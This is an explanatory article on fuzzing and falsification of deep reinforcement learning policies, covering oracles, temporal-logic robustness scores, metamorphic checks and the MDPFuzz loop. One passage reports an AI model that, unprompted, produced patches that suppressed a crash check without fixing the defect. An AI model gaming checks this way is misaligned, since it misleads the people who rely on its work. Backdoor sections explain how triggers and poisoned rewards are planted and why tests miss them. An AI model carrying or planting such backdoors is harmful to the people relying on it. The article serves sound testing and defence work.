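# Fuzzing and search-based falsification of deep reinforcement learning policies

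## What a search for failures looks for in a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. The software takes actions in an environment, usually a simulator, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Engineers apply the technique to robots, drones and self-driving cars. A network trained this way can do well in almost every situation and still fail in a few. Fuzzing and falsification are two families of methods for finding those failures before deployment. Fuzzing runs many inputs, mutates the promising ones and runs them again. Falsification starts from a stated requirement, such as "the robot does not fall", and searches for one run that violates it.

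### Policy, episode and return

BipedalWalker, a common test bed, simulates a two-legged robot that has to walk across randomly generated rough ground. At every time step, the controller receives an observation (joint angles, body speed and the shape of the ground ahead) and returns an action, a set of forces for the leg joints. The simulator then computes the next state and gives a reward for progress or a penalty for a fall.

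Mathematically, such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many robots observe only part of the state, so the description of their task also needs a set Ω of possible observations.

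The policy, written π, is the trained network that maps an observation to an action. An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end condition. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, divide the end states into goal states, where the policy has done its task, and unsafe states, such as a fall. The return is the total reward over the episode, usually discounted:

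return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A small γ makes the policy favour immediate rewards, while a γ close to 1 makes it give later rewards nearly equal weight. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, which is an average over starting states and chance events and puts no extra weight on the worst episode.

### What a tester can vary, and what a tester can see

A test case is a starting state or environment configuration, with any disturbances added. The tester runs the policy for one episode on each test case, then applies the oracle, a rule for telling failure from success. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) describe a BipedalWalker test case by 15 numbers, including some for the shape of the terrain, and count a fall within 300 steps as a failure. The policy they test has about 690,000 weights and fails in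 1.6% of random test cases. A search for failures explores that 15-dimensional space for points where the robot falls.

A tester can set some conditions before the episode begins. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the tester can choose the car's starting position. In the driving simulator CARLA, Kang and colleagues use 66 numbers to set the route, the weather, the initial state of the car and the positions of other vehicles. A tester can make other changes while the policy runs, such as shoving a robot or making the ground slippery. A tester can also falsify the observations, as Guo and colleagues do with MARLSafe, a method that alters the input slightly so that the policy becomes less likely to take its best action. Where several agents share an environment, a tester can turn some of them against the rest. ARTS, a method by Phan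 and colleagues, does this to a chosen fraction of the team.

What a failure shows about a policy depends on what the tester varies. If a robot falls on terrain that the simulator's own generator could have produced, it might fall the same way in ordinary use. If it falls after the tester alters its sensor readings, the fall is evidence about how the policy behaves under attack or with faulty sensors. A tester who varies the terrain too freely may also create a wall that no robot could climb. Tappler and colleagues call a state "bad" if every policy ends up in an unsafe state from there, so a failure that starts in a bad state is not evidence of a flaw in the policy.

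Chance can also change the outcome of a test case. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, separate the initial conditions x, which the tester sets, from the remaining randomness Z, which the tester neither controls nor observes. The outcome c(x, Z) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so each test case has its own failure probability, f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1), and a single run without a failure does not show that x is safe. Tappler and colleagues therefore run each test case several times and average the results. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, instead fix the simulator's random numbers in BipedalWalker, so that the same input always gives the same result. This makes failures reproducible but tests only one of the many ways the episode could have gone.

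A policy often fails early in training, and later training fixes many of those failures. *DreamTest* (2026) therefore defines the targets of testing as the configurations on which the trained policy still fails. It reruns configurations on the final policy because labels recorded during training may no longer be correct.

Testers also differ in what they can see. A black-box tester can run the policy and observe the results but not see inside the network. A white-box tester can also read the weights, the gradients (how the output shifts when the input changes slightly) and, in many policies, the Q-values, which are the network's estimates of each action's expected return. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives two examples of white-box methods. DRLFuzz mutates test cases using the gradient of the Q-network. STARLA uses Q-values to turn an episode into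 a string of bits, from which a second model predicts failure. Kang and colleagues, however, call STARLA a "data-box" method. It does depend on records of passed and failed test cases, and somebody who downloads a policy from the internet will have its weights but often no such records. Black-box methods have the fewest requirements and carry over most easily from one policy to another.

### Natural failures and injected backdoors

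A natural failure is an unintended result of training. The policy may have seen the situation too rarely to learn it, or the reward may have done little to encourage handling it well. An injected backdoor is planted deliberately by an attacker with access to training. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) plant backdoors by training a policy on ten parallel copies of the environment. Eight copies are clean, and two contain a trigger and a changed reward that favours the attacker's chosen behaviour. The policy learns the ordinary task and a second behaviour that stays dormant until the trigger appears.

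Ordinary evaluation is unlikely to distinguish backdoored policies from clean ones. In the three grid worlds and one simulated robot task that Ashcraft and colleagues study, the success rates of backdoored and clean policies differ by at most about one percentage point on episodes without the trigger. In the grid worlds, they kept only policies that passed a performance threshold, but this weakens the result only slightly, since an attacker would also discard failed attempts.

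Triggers differ in whether the environment can produce them. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations that belong to Ω, the set of possible observations. A pattern in observations outside Ω is a "simple" trigger, which later work calls out-of-distribution. In the video game Breakout, a particular combination of ball speed, direction and position is in-distribution because it can occur during play. In Atari Boxing, a greyed-out corner of the screen is out-of-distribution because the game never draws one. An attacker has to alter the image between the sensor and the network to use the grey corner, but can use the Breakout trigger by arranging for that combination to occur or waiting for it.

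A tester who varies starting states, configurations and the behaviour of other agents can in principle reach an in-distribution trigger, but these changes can never produce a grey corner. To find that trigger, the tester has to alter the observations themselves.

A search that could find a trigger in principle may still take a very long time to do so. One trigger in the 2025 work is a pattern of colours on nine wall squares, each of which takes one of six colours at random in every episode. Only one of the 6⁹ = 10,077,696 possible patterns is the trigger. An attacker has reason to choose a trigger this rare, since one that appeared often would lower the policy's test scores and reveal the backdoor. The boundary of "in-distribution" is also less clear in practice than the definition suggests, and Ashcraft and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked it out rigorously.

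### Why the average return misses rare failures

Suppose a robot earns a return of 300 for a successful walk and −100 for a fall, and it falls in one episode out of 10,000. Its average return is 299.96, which is 0.04 less than that of a policy that never falls. This difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation between episodes.

One might answer that the penalty is too small, and that a reward function which priced a disaster properly would make the average informative. The true average would indeed move, but a tester can only estimate it from a sample. If the loss in an episode ranges from 0 to a, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an estimate within ε of the truth, with probability 1 − δ, once the number of episodes n reaches

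n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of trips needed for the guarantee grows with the square of a, the weight given to a crash. Uesato and colleagues describe a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Giving crashes that much weight multiplies the number of trips needed by about 10¹⁶.

Their experiments show the same limitation in practice. They compared 50 versions of a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid standing, saved at intervals during training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. They also could not assume that the last version was the safest, because the failure rate rose and fell during training, whereas the average return in such tasks usually climbs fairly steadily.

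Counting failures directly makes the difficulty plain. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of episodes, one episode misses it with probability 1 − p and N independent episodes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, this comes to about 9.5%, so a tester who runs a thousand episodes will most likely see no failures. The table applies the formula to rates from the works above and to a spacecraft-landing policy (Lunar Lander) that Mazouni and Gotlieb found the hardest to test of their seven cases. The last row assumes that all colour patterns are equally likely and that the backdoor always fires.

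| Event | Rate in random episodes | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker falls (Kang and colleagues) | 1.6% | over 99.9% | about 190 |
| Lunar Lander fails (Mazouni and Gotlieb) | about 0.5% | 99.3% | about 600 |
| Invented example | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| Humanoid falls (Uesato and colleagues) | 1 in 110,000 | 0.9% | about 330,000 |
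| Nine-square colour trigger appears (Ashcraft and colleagues) | 1 in 10,077,696 | 0.01% | about 30 million |

The humanoid policy learned its task in fewer than 300,000 episodes, and random testing would need more episodes than that to have a good chance of finding a single fall.

The same formula also bounds the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. If N random episodes show no failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had reported series of operations without complications. Kang and colleagues estimate a policy's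 failure rate on 1,000 random configurations. Finding no failures in a test of that size would still be consistent with a true rate of 0.3%.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Ten thousand walks over gentle terrain without a failure put the failure rate on gentle terrain below 0.03%, but they don't bound the rate on steep terrain. The bound is least useful for backdoors, because the colour trigger appears in one in ten million random episodes but in every episode where the attacker has painted the wall. The rule also requires a random sample, which a deliberate search doesn't provide. The share of failing test cases in a fuzzing run therefore measures how well the search targets failures, and the tester can't use it as the policy's failure rate without correcting for how the search chose its cases.

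### Where fuzzing and falsification come from

Programmers were already feeding random input to programs on punch cards in the 1950s, before the practice was called fuzzing, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter, dates the start of fuzz testing to a night in the autumn of 1988, when a storm put noise on the telephone line connecting one of its authors to a university computer. The noise arrived as stray characters, which crashed ordinary programs. Barton Miller and colleagues then fed random characters, which they called "fuzz", to 88 UNIX utilities and published the results in 1990. Between 25% and 33% of the programs crashed, according to *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Wilson, 2021). When Miller's group repeated the test some thirty years later, between 12% and 19% still crashed or hung, depending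 on the operating system.

Falsification comes from control engineering. An engineer simulates a machine and its controller, writes down a requirement (the car keeps a safe distance from the one in front), and uses an optimiser to search for inputs that break it. One violating run shows that the system does not meet the requirement, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that it does, since the search may have missed the inputs that cause failures. In 2017 Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia extended falsification to machines with learned components. A year later Uesato and colleagues searched for failures of a whole policy from end to end, and regarded the earlier line of work as complementary to their own.

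Software testers also began looking for failures in trained policies. In 2022 Tappler and colleagues applied depth-first search and fuzzing, both taken from program testing, to policies that play Super Mario Bros. In the same year Pang and colleagues published MDPFuzz, a black-box fuzzer for policies in general. By 2026 Kang and colleagues had compared five such tools with plain random testing. A fuzzer for UNIX programs can count a crash as a failure, but a policy returns an action whatever happens, so somebody has to decide which episodes count as failures.

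## How a test decides that a policy has failed

An oracle turns the record of an episode into a verdict. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it in two steps:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), which equals 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

The function exec runs the policy π on the test case x and outputs the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that episode. A second function, TC, then checks the trajectory against a failure criterion. The simulator and the policy determine exec, so the tester only has to choose TC, usually a crash condition, a threshold on the return or a requirement in temporal logic.

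### Crash conditions and return thresholds

A crash condition is an event that the simulator already detects, such as a collision or a fall. Testers often count missed deadlines as crashes too. Kang and colleagues count a MountainCar episode as a crash if the car has not passed a set position within 200 steps. They count a CARLA episode as a crash if the car collides or fails to reach its destination within 200 steps, so a car stuck in traffic gets the same verdict as a car that hits a pedestrian.

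The deadline is needed because a policy can satisfy a bare "no collision" rule by standing still. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated repair of robot software, reports that ten of its fifteen early tasks had this flaw because they checked only for collisions. The team predicted that a patch would pass if it suppressed the crash but left the defect in place, and then tested this. One such patch passed although the robot had travelled only 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. An AI model then produced the same kind of patch, unprompted, in all five episodes.

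A return threshold needs only the total reward, which any training setup already records. AgentFuzz, one of the fuzzers that Kang and colleagues survey, fails an episode if its total reward falls below a preset level. A threshold can catch poor behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also pass dangerous behaviour. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguish a reward fault (the return is too low) from a functional fault (the episode contains a state that breaks a requirement). In their example, a car on a highway gains a point for each time step above 60 miles per hour and loses a point for each step below, with a threshold of 100. A car that drives at 25 miles per hour throughout has only a reward fault, while one that speeds, collects 120 points and then hits another vehicle has only a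 functional fault.

When a test judges failure by the return, a penalty for crashing makes crashes easier to detect, but discounting can shrink that penalty. With a penalty of 100 points and a discount factor of 0.95, a crash at step 45 lowers the return by 100 × 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 points. The threshold is also hard to choose. Episodes on difficult terrain have lower returns even when the policy acts correctly, so a strict threshold marks good runs on hard terrain as failures, and a lenient one passes bad runs on easy terrain.

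### Temporal-logic requirements and the robustness score

Temporal logic lets a tester state requirements about the order and timing of events. Signal temporal logic, the version common in falsification, builds requirements from comparisons such as "distance > 2" and words such as "and", "always", "eventually" and "until". It also gives each trajectory a robustness score, ρ, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if the trajectory violates it. The size of the score is the margin by which the requirement is met or violated.

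For a single comparison, the score is the measured value minus the threshold. For "and", it is the lower of the two scores, as *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) sets out. "Always" takes the lowest score over a time interval and "eventually" takes the highest, according to *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020). If d(t) is the distance to an obstacle in metres, the requirement "always stay more than 2 metres from the obstacle" therefore has the score

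ρ = minimum over t of (d(t) − 2).

The table works this out for two invented runs of five time steps each.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: distance (m) | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 | |
| Run A: distance − 2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Run B: distance (m) | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 | |
| Run B: distance − 2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.4 |

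Run A meets the requirement with 30 centimetres to spare, and Run B breaks it by 40 centimetres. A collision check would pass both. The score is also useful for comparing passing runs. If a small change to the starting position lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1, the search has moved closer to a violation. Many falsification tools therefore give the score to an optimiser, which tries to push it below zero.

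A second clause, "eventually come within 1 metre of the goal", rules out the robot that stands still. If the robot stays 5 metres from the obstacle and 8 metres from the goal, the "always" clause scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the "eventually" clause scores 1 − 8 = −7. Joining the clauses with "and" takes the lower score, −7, so the robot fails.

The score has weaknesses. "Always" counts only the worst moment, so a robot that passes within 2.3 metres once gets the same score as one that stays at 2.3 metres for the whole episode. If a requirement combines a distance in metres with a speed limit in kilometres per hour, "and" compares the two numbers directly despite their different units, and a search may use its whole budget on whichever clause happens to have the smaller one. The score also depends on the recorded signals being correct. During the work on *RoboBugBench*, a software change cut the telemetry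 link, and for about a day every episode recorded zeros while the robots navigated normally. Two automatic checks missed the fault because neither read the telemetry.

A requirement can also be too strict. A presentation by the Toyota Research Institute of North America describes "Never crash" as insufficient for a car that shares the road with an adversarial driver, and lists writing the missing "unless" clause as a challenge.

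### Failures that no policy could avoid

A crash condition, a return threshold and a temporal-logic requirement can all report a failure that starts in a "bad" state, from which no policy could have succeeded. To exclude such cases, let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and let P*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s. The state s reveals a bug if

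P(π, s) > P*(s).

P*(s), the best achievable result from state s, is hard to calculate exactly because that means solving the task optimally, and engineers train networks largely because they can't do that. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) instead uses optimistic and pessimistic bounds on P*(s). If even the pessimistic bound is better than what the policy achieved, the policy has a bug.

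A large share of the failures a test reports can be unavoidable. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues searched for alternatives in the Lunar Lander states where their policy failed, and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. They had generated those states partly by random actions, which can leave a lander with no way to avoid failing, so the share may be lower for ordinary starting states.

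**Metamorphic oracles.** Eniser and colleagues avoid calculating P* by comparing the policy with itself. In software testing, a metamorphic relation states how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Their relation uses an easier version of the same state, which they call a relaxation. In their highway game, removing a car ahead of the policy's own car gives a relaxation, since any driving decisions that avoided a crash before would still avoid one. If t is an easier version of s, then P*(t) ≤ P*(s). Now suppose the policy fails more often on t than on s. Then

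P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t),

so t reveals a bug, although nobody has calculated P*.

One oracle starts from a state on which the policy fails and tries up to 500 slightly harder versions of it, each with, for example, one extra car at a safe distance. If the policy succeeds on any of them with the same random numbers, the original failure was avoidable. In the highway game, where it was feasible to determine exactly which failures were avoidable, this method found an average of 71.2 out of 79.8. Another method, which checks whether the policy changes its decision when the task gets easier, found 40.3.

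The method misses a bug when the policy also fails on all the harder versions, so it is weakest where the policy is consistently bad. Fixing the random numbers can also make a reasonable risk look like a mistake, because another policy may have succeeded only by luck. This mattered little in Lunar Lander. When Eniser and colleagues compared failure rates over 50 runs, 98% of the reported failures still counted as bugs.

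Someone also has to design the relaxations that make a state easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automated this step for classical planning, where each action has only one possible outcome. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues) extended the idea from crashes to returns, on the principle that a policy should earn at least as much on the easier state as on the original. Its test needs no threshold. It runs the policy N times on each state and reports a bug only if the policy earns less on the easier state in all N pairs of runs. If the two states had the same distribution of returns, this would happen by chance about once in 2^N comparisons.

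**Differential checks.** A tester can also compare the policy with another. In their comparison of fuzzers, Kang and colleagues count a failure only if an independently trained validation policy succeeds on the same test case, since that success proves the task was possible. The check needs no relaxations, but it discards any real bug that the two policies share, and policies trained in the same simulator may well share some. The validation policies failed in 0% of random tests for MountainCar and BipedalWalker and in 2.5% for CARLA. These rates don't measure how the validation policies perform on the unusual cases that a fuzzer selects.

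*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares the final policy with versions of it saved earlier in training. If an earlier version does better on a state, the final policy has a bug there. This avoids training a separate policy, but because the versions share a training history, they are more likely to fail on the same states.

**Fault analysis.** A state can reveal a bug long before the policy makes its mistake. Suppose a car turns a corner and, 27 steps later, accelerates towards a wall. A better policy could have avoided the crash from any state in between, so all those states count as bugs, but the mistake is the acceleration. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) calls such a decision a fault. It defines a state as safe if some policy can avoid every unsafe state from there,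 whatever chance events occur. A fault is a decision in a safe state that can lead to a state that is not safe.

One method finds faults by working backwards along a failed run and searching at each state for an alternative policy that stays safe. The search can also limit the alternative to at most r decisions that differ from the original policy's in any one run. If an alternative exists for r = 1, changing a single decision would have prevented the failure. Without a limit, the search found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and nearly always exactly one.

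That search often succeeded quickly because it found a loop that stays safe forever. A truck that shuttles back and forth without ever delivering its load is safe by this definition, so a failure may count as "avoidable" only because the policy could have given up the task. The method also needs a model that lists every possible outcome of each action. Jain and colleagues had such models for puzzles, trucks on a line and simple control problems, but a driving simulator usually produces one sampled outcome at a time. Schmalz and Jain (2026) showed in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* that, even with a model, the search algorithm can take exponential time in the number of states, and they offer a replacement that takes at most polynomial time.

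### Which oracles can register a backdoor

An oracle can detect a backdoor only if the triggered behaviour changes something the oracle measures. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea) gives the attacker two objectives, and neither requires any damage. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the attacker's target action, π⁺ the backdoored policy, π a clean policy, and V the expected return from a state in the ordinary task.

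- Attack success: maximise the average of π⁺(δ(s), a⁺), the probability of the target action when the trigger is present.
- Stealth: minimise the average of |V(s) under π⁺ − V(s) under π|, the difference in return when the trigger is absent.

Rathbun and colleagues want the policy to take the target action "irrespective of consequence", and they build this into the reward. If the policy takes action a in a triggered state and arrives in state s′, the attacker replaces its reward with

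1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′),

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and V(s′) is now the value of s′ in the poisoned task. A reinforcement learning algorithm judges an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, γV(s′). The two γV(s′) terms cancel, which leaves 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else. The policy therefore learns to take the target action whether it wrecks the car or makes no difference.

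Rathbun and colleagues tested a backdoor attack that makes a policy take a target action when a trigger appears in its observations. Across six environments, from video games to stock trading, the attack reached a 100% success rate, and without the trigger the policies kept at least 96.5% of a clean policy's return. The researchers measured success by adding the trigger to every observation of an ordinary episode and calculating the probability of the target action. Neither figure measures the return a policy earns while the trigger is present. Suppose a walking robot normally earns 300 points and fails the test if it earns less than 200. If a trigger that appears for one time step forces an action that lowers its return by 5 points, the robot earns 295 and passes, even though the backdoor worked.

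Other attackers do aim to cause damage. Rathbun and colleagues describe BadRL, an earlier attack that uses a separate network to choose the states in which the target action does the most harm. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that an activated backdoor in a single policy often causes a sharp drop in return or makes the policy repeat the same target action. A return threshold could catch the drop but could miss the repeated action if the repetition barely lowers the return.

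A backdoor can also change the policy's whole plan. *UNIDOOR* (2025) gives the example of a trigger that redirects a self-driving car from a school to a hospital. The car may drive safely the whole way, so a test that checks only for collisions would miss the change. The requirement "eventually reach the school" would catch it, but the tester must have thought to specify the destination.

Checks for avoidability don't remove this limitation, since they start from a failure that another criterion has already reported. They are more useful once a trigger causes a crash. A separately trained validation policy is unlikely to contain the same backdoor, so it will probably succeed on the same case and show that the failure was avoidable. Earlier versions of the same policy are less reliable, because the attacker may have poisoned them too. A metamorphic oracle also works for triggers such as the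 greyed-out corner in Atari Boxing. The grey patch does not make the game harder, so a policy that wins without it and loses with it has a bug.

A tester has to compare actions instead of outcomes to catch a backdoor whose target action is harmless. If a change to the observation is irrelevant to the task, the policy should act as it did before. This rule could detect a SleeperNets backdoor even when the return stays the same. It does not work for in-distribution triggers. For example, the position of the ball in Breakout can be a trigger, but a good policy should also respond to it. Policies without a backdoor also sometimes change their action after an irrelevant change, so methods that reconstruct triggers need another rule to separate unusually strong effects from ordinary sensitivity.

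### ROSA, a backdoor oracle for ordinary software

In conventional software, *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) detects code-level backdoors, which are hidden features in a program's own code, such as a secret password that always works. A well-written backdoor does not crash the program, so an ordinary fuzzer can trigger one without reporting anything. ROSA adds a metamorphic oracle to AFL++, a widely used fuzzer. The oracle relies on similar inputs having similar effects outside the program. Wrong passwords, for example, should all lead to an error message, so a wrong password that starts a command is suspicious.

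ROSA first fuzzes the program, for one minute in the main experiments, and stores inputs that take different paths through the code. It then fuzzes for hours and matches each new input with the most similar stored one. To measure similarity, it counts the edges (jumps from one block of code to the next) that only one of the two inputs uses. If the two inputs cause different kinds of system call (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a process), ROSA produces a report.

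In a worked example, a new input uses edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 and makes the calls "read" and "open". Stored input A uses edges 1 and 3, so it differs from the new input by two edges. Stored input B uses only edge 2, so it differs by three. ROSA therefore compares the new input with A. A makes only the call "open", so ROSA reports the extra "read" for a person to check.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were authentic, from router software and attacks on open-source projects, and ten were synthetic. They ran ROSA ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours per run, and ten more times on one router with better starting inputs. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs, after an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven reports per backdoor, which took roughly two minutes each. Stringer, the only competing tool that still worked, found 4 of the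 17.

In all 24 unsuccessful runs, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever it did produce one, the oracle recognised it. Thirteen of the 24 runs were on a single router, whose backdoor ROSA missed in all ten runs with the standard starting inputs and in three of the ten with better ones. The benchmark leaves out the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz, which a fuzzer has no realistic chance of triggering because it responds only to a message signed with the attacker's private key. The results are therefore strong evidence that the oracle recognises triggered backdoors, but weaker evidence that fuzzing can reach a well-protected trigger.

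Several of ROSA's assumptions fail for a neural policy:

- **Different behaviour takes a different path through the code.** A typical policy network performs the same multiplications and additions for every observation, so edges cannot show which observations are similar. A tester could compare the activity of the network's neurons instead, but those values vary continuously and need a cut-off.
- **The backdoor has an unusual kind of effect.** A hidden command that opens a shell makes system calls that similar inputs do not. A backdoored policy chooses an action from its normal repertoire, and a clean policy may also brake in one state and accelerate in a very similar one.
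- **The fuzzer can work out the trigger piece by piece.** AFL++ can split a comparison with a secret password into single bytes and guess them in turn. A network has no such comparison in its code, because training spreads the response to the trigger across its weights.
- **A person can recognise the damage.** In one of the authentic cases, a file server opened a shell with full administrator rights, which no file server should do. A slight turn of the steering wheel gives a reviewer much less to go on.

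## How coverage-guided fuzzing of a policy works

Most test cases pass, so a fuzzer needs a rule for choosing which passing cases to mutate again. For ordinary software, the usual rule is to keep inputs that increase code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run so far. Suppose an image viewer has a bug in the routine that unpacks compressed files. Random bytes almost never reach that routine. If an input does reach it without causing a crash, the fuzzer keeps that input because slightly changed versions will probably run the same routine and may trigger the bug.

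This rule provides little guidance when testing a neural network. A policy network performs the same arithmetic for every observation, so the first step of the first test runs nearly all of its code, and coverage hardly rises after that. The simulator's code branches, for instance when two objects touch, but those branches reflect events in the simulated world and provide little information about the policy's decisions.

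### From neurons to visited states

To test image classifiers, researchers measured coverage of neurons instead of lines of code. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with their tool DeepXplore. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The measure requires white-box access and is poorly suited to policies. An episode of 300 time steps feeds 300 observations to the network, so one ordinary run may already cover most of the neurons. Pang, Yuan and Wang argued in *MDPFuzz* (2021), the preprint of their 2022 paper, that neuron coverage also treats each neuron separately and ignores how one state leads to the next.

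*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also cites an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues on two networks that play MountainCar. High neuron coverage was not associated with high return, and an agent could reach full coverage just by exploring too much. The experiment used only one toy game and looked at return, not the number of bugs found.

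Neuron activity carries some information about failures. Pang and colleagues recorded it in five decision-making models and found that runs ending in a crash formed clusters apart from normal runs, while randomly mutated runs mixed with the normal ones. A detector built on these clusters scored above 0.78 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of the difference may arise because a robot about to fall is in an unusual posture. Counting the neurons above a threshold discards most of the pattern that the detector used.

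A black-box tester can measure coverage of the states that the policy visits. The simplest method divides each state variable into intervals, which turns the state space into a grid, and counts the visited cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. BipedalWalker's observation has 24 variables, so five intervals for each give 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, cells. In a 12-hour run on this robot, Pang and colleagues tried 6,695 mutated terrains for up to 300 time steps each. That gives at most about 2 million states, enough to fill one cell in 30 billion. Almost every run would therefore count as new, but a much coarser grid would put very different runs in the same cell.

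Sequences of states also matter more than single states. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues forced a car to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. The car collided in none of 1,000 runs when they did this in one frame out of 100, but in 11.5% of runs when they did it in half of the frames. A useful coverage measure should therefore compare whole runs.

MDPFuzz fits a probability distribution to the earlier runs and calculates how likely each new run is under that distribution. For CARLA runs of 100 time steps, this took 0.25 seconds, however many runs had come before. Measuring the distance from the new run to every earlier run gets slower as the records grow. It took about 5 seconds with 100 stored runs and 157 seconds with 3,000.

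### The MDPFuzz loop

MDPFuzz needs only the states the policy visits and the return it collects. It changes only the starting state, because a change halfway through an episode could create a sudden jump that a real car would never encounter.

The test begins with two hours of random sampling, which fills a pool of starting states. MDPFuzz runs the policy twice for each starting state s. The run from s itself gives the return r, and a run from a slightly perturbed state s + Δs gives the return r_Δ. The sensitivity of s is

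E(s) = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖,

where ‖Δs‖ is the size of the perturbation. A high sensitivity means that a small change in the starting state makes a large difference to the return, as often happens near the border between success and failure.

Twelve hours of fuzzing follow. In each iteration, MDPFuzz draws a starting state sₖ from the pool with probability

E(sₖ) / (E(s₁) + E(s₂) + … + E(sₙ)),

where n is the current size of the pool. A state with twice the sensitivity of another is therefore twice as likely to be drawn.

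MDPFuzz then mutates the chosen state differently for each simulator. In CARLA, it shifts the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and the simulator rejects impossible arrangements. In BipedalWalker, it changes the order of flat ground, steps, pits and stumps, always leaving a flat stretch between obstacles so that a good policy can get past them. For ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it changes the starting positions and speeds of two planes and caps the speeds at 1,100 feet per second.

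The policy runs for one episode from the mutated state. If it fails, MDPFuzz records the failure and does not mutate that case again. If it passes, MDPFuzz adds the mutant to the pool when at least one of these conditions holds:

- The return is lower than the return from the state that MDPFuzz mutated.
- The density of the run, which measures how closely it resembles earlier runs, is below a threshold τ.

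MDPFuzz discards all other mutants. Each new member of the pool also needs a sensitivity score, which takes one more episode.

The return condition keeps mutants with lower and lower returns, so the search can approach a failure in small steps. A pass-or-fail oracle can't guide the search this way because it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable success. The return is only a rough guide, because a robot that walks slowly but safely also gets a lower return. The density condition keeps runs that look different from earlier ones even if their returns are no lower, so that the search does not spend all its time in one region.

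### How MDPFuzz calculates the density of a run

Let a run consist of the states s₀, s₁, …, s_{M−1}. If each state depends only on the one before it, as the Markov property requires, the probability density of the whole run is the density of its first state times the density of each transition:

p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_{M−1} | s_{M−2}).

The density of a transition equals the joint density of the two states divided by the density of the earlier one. This gives the formula that MDPFuzz uses:

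d = p(s₀) × ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t), with t running from 0 to M − 2.

The formula replaces one very large estimation problem with two smaller ones. A 300-step BipedalWalker run contains 300 × 24 = 7,200 numbers, but MDPFuzz needs only a distribution over single states (24 variables) and one over pairs of consecutive states (48 variables). These distributions work for runs of any length. If the policy observes only part of the state, the Markov property may not hold exactly for the observations, which would make the density an approximation.

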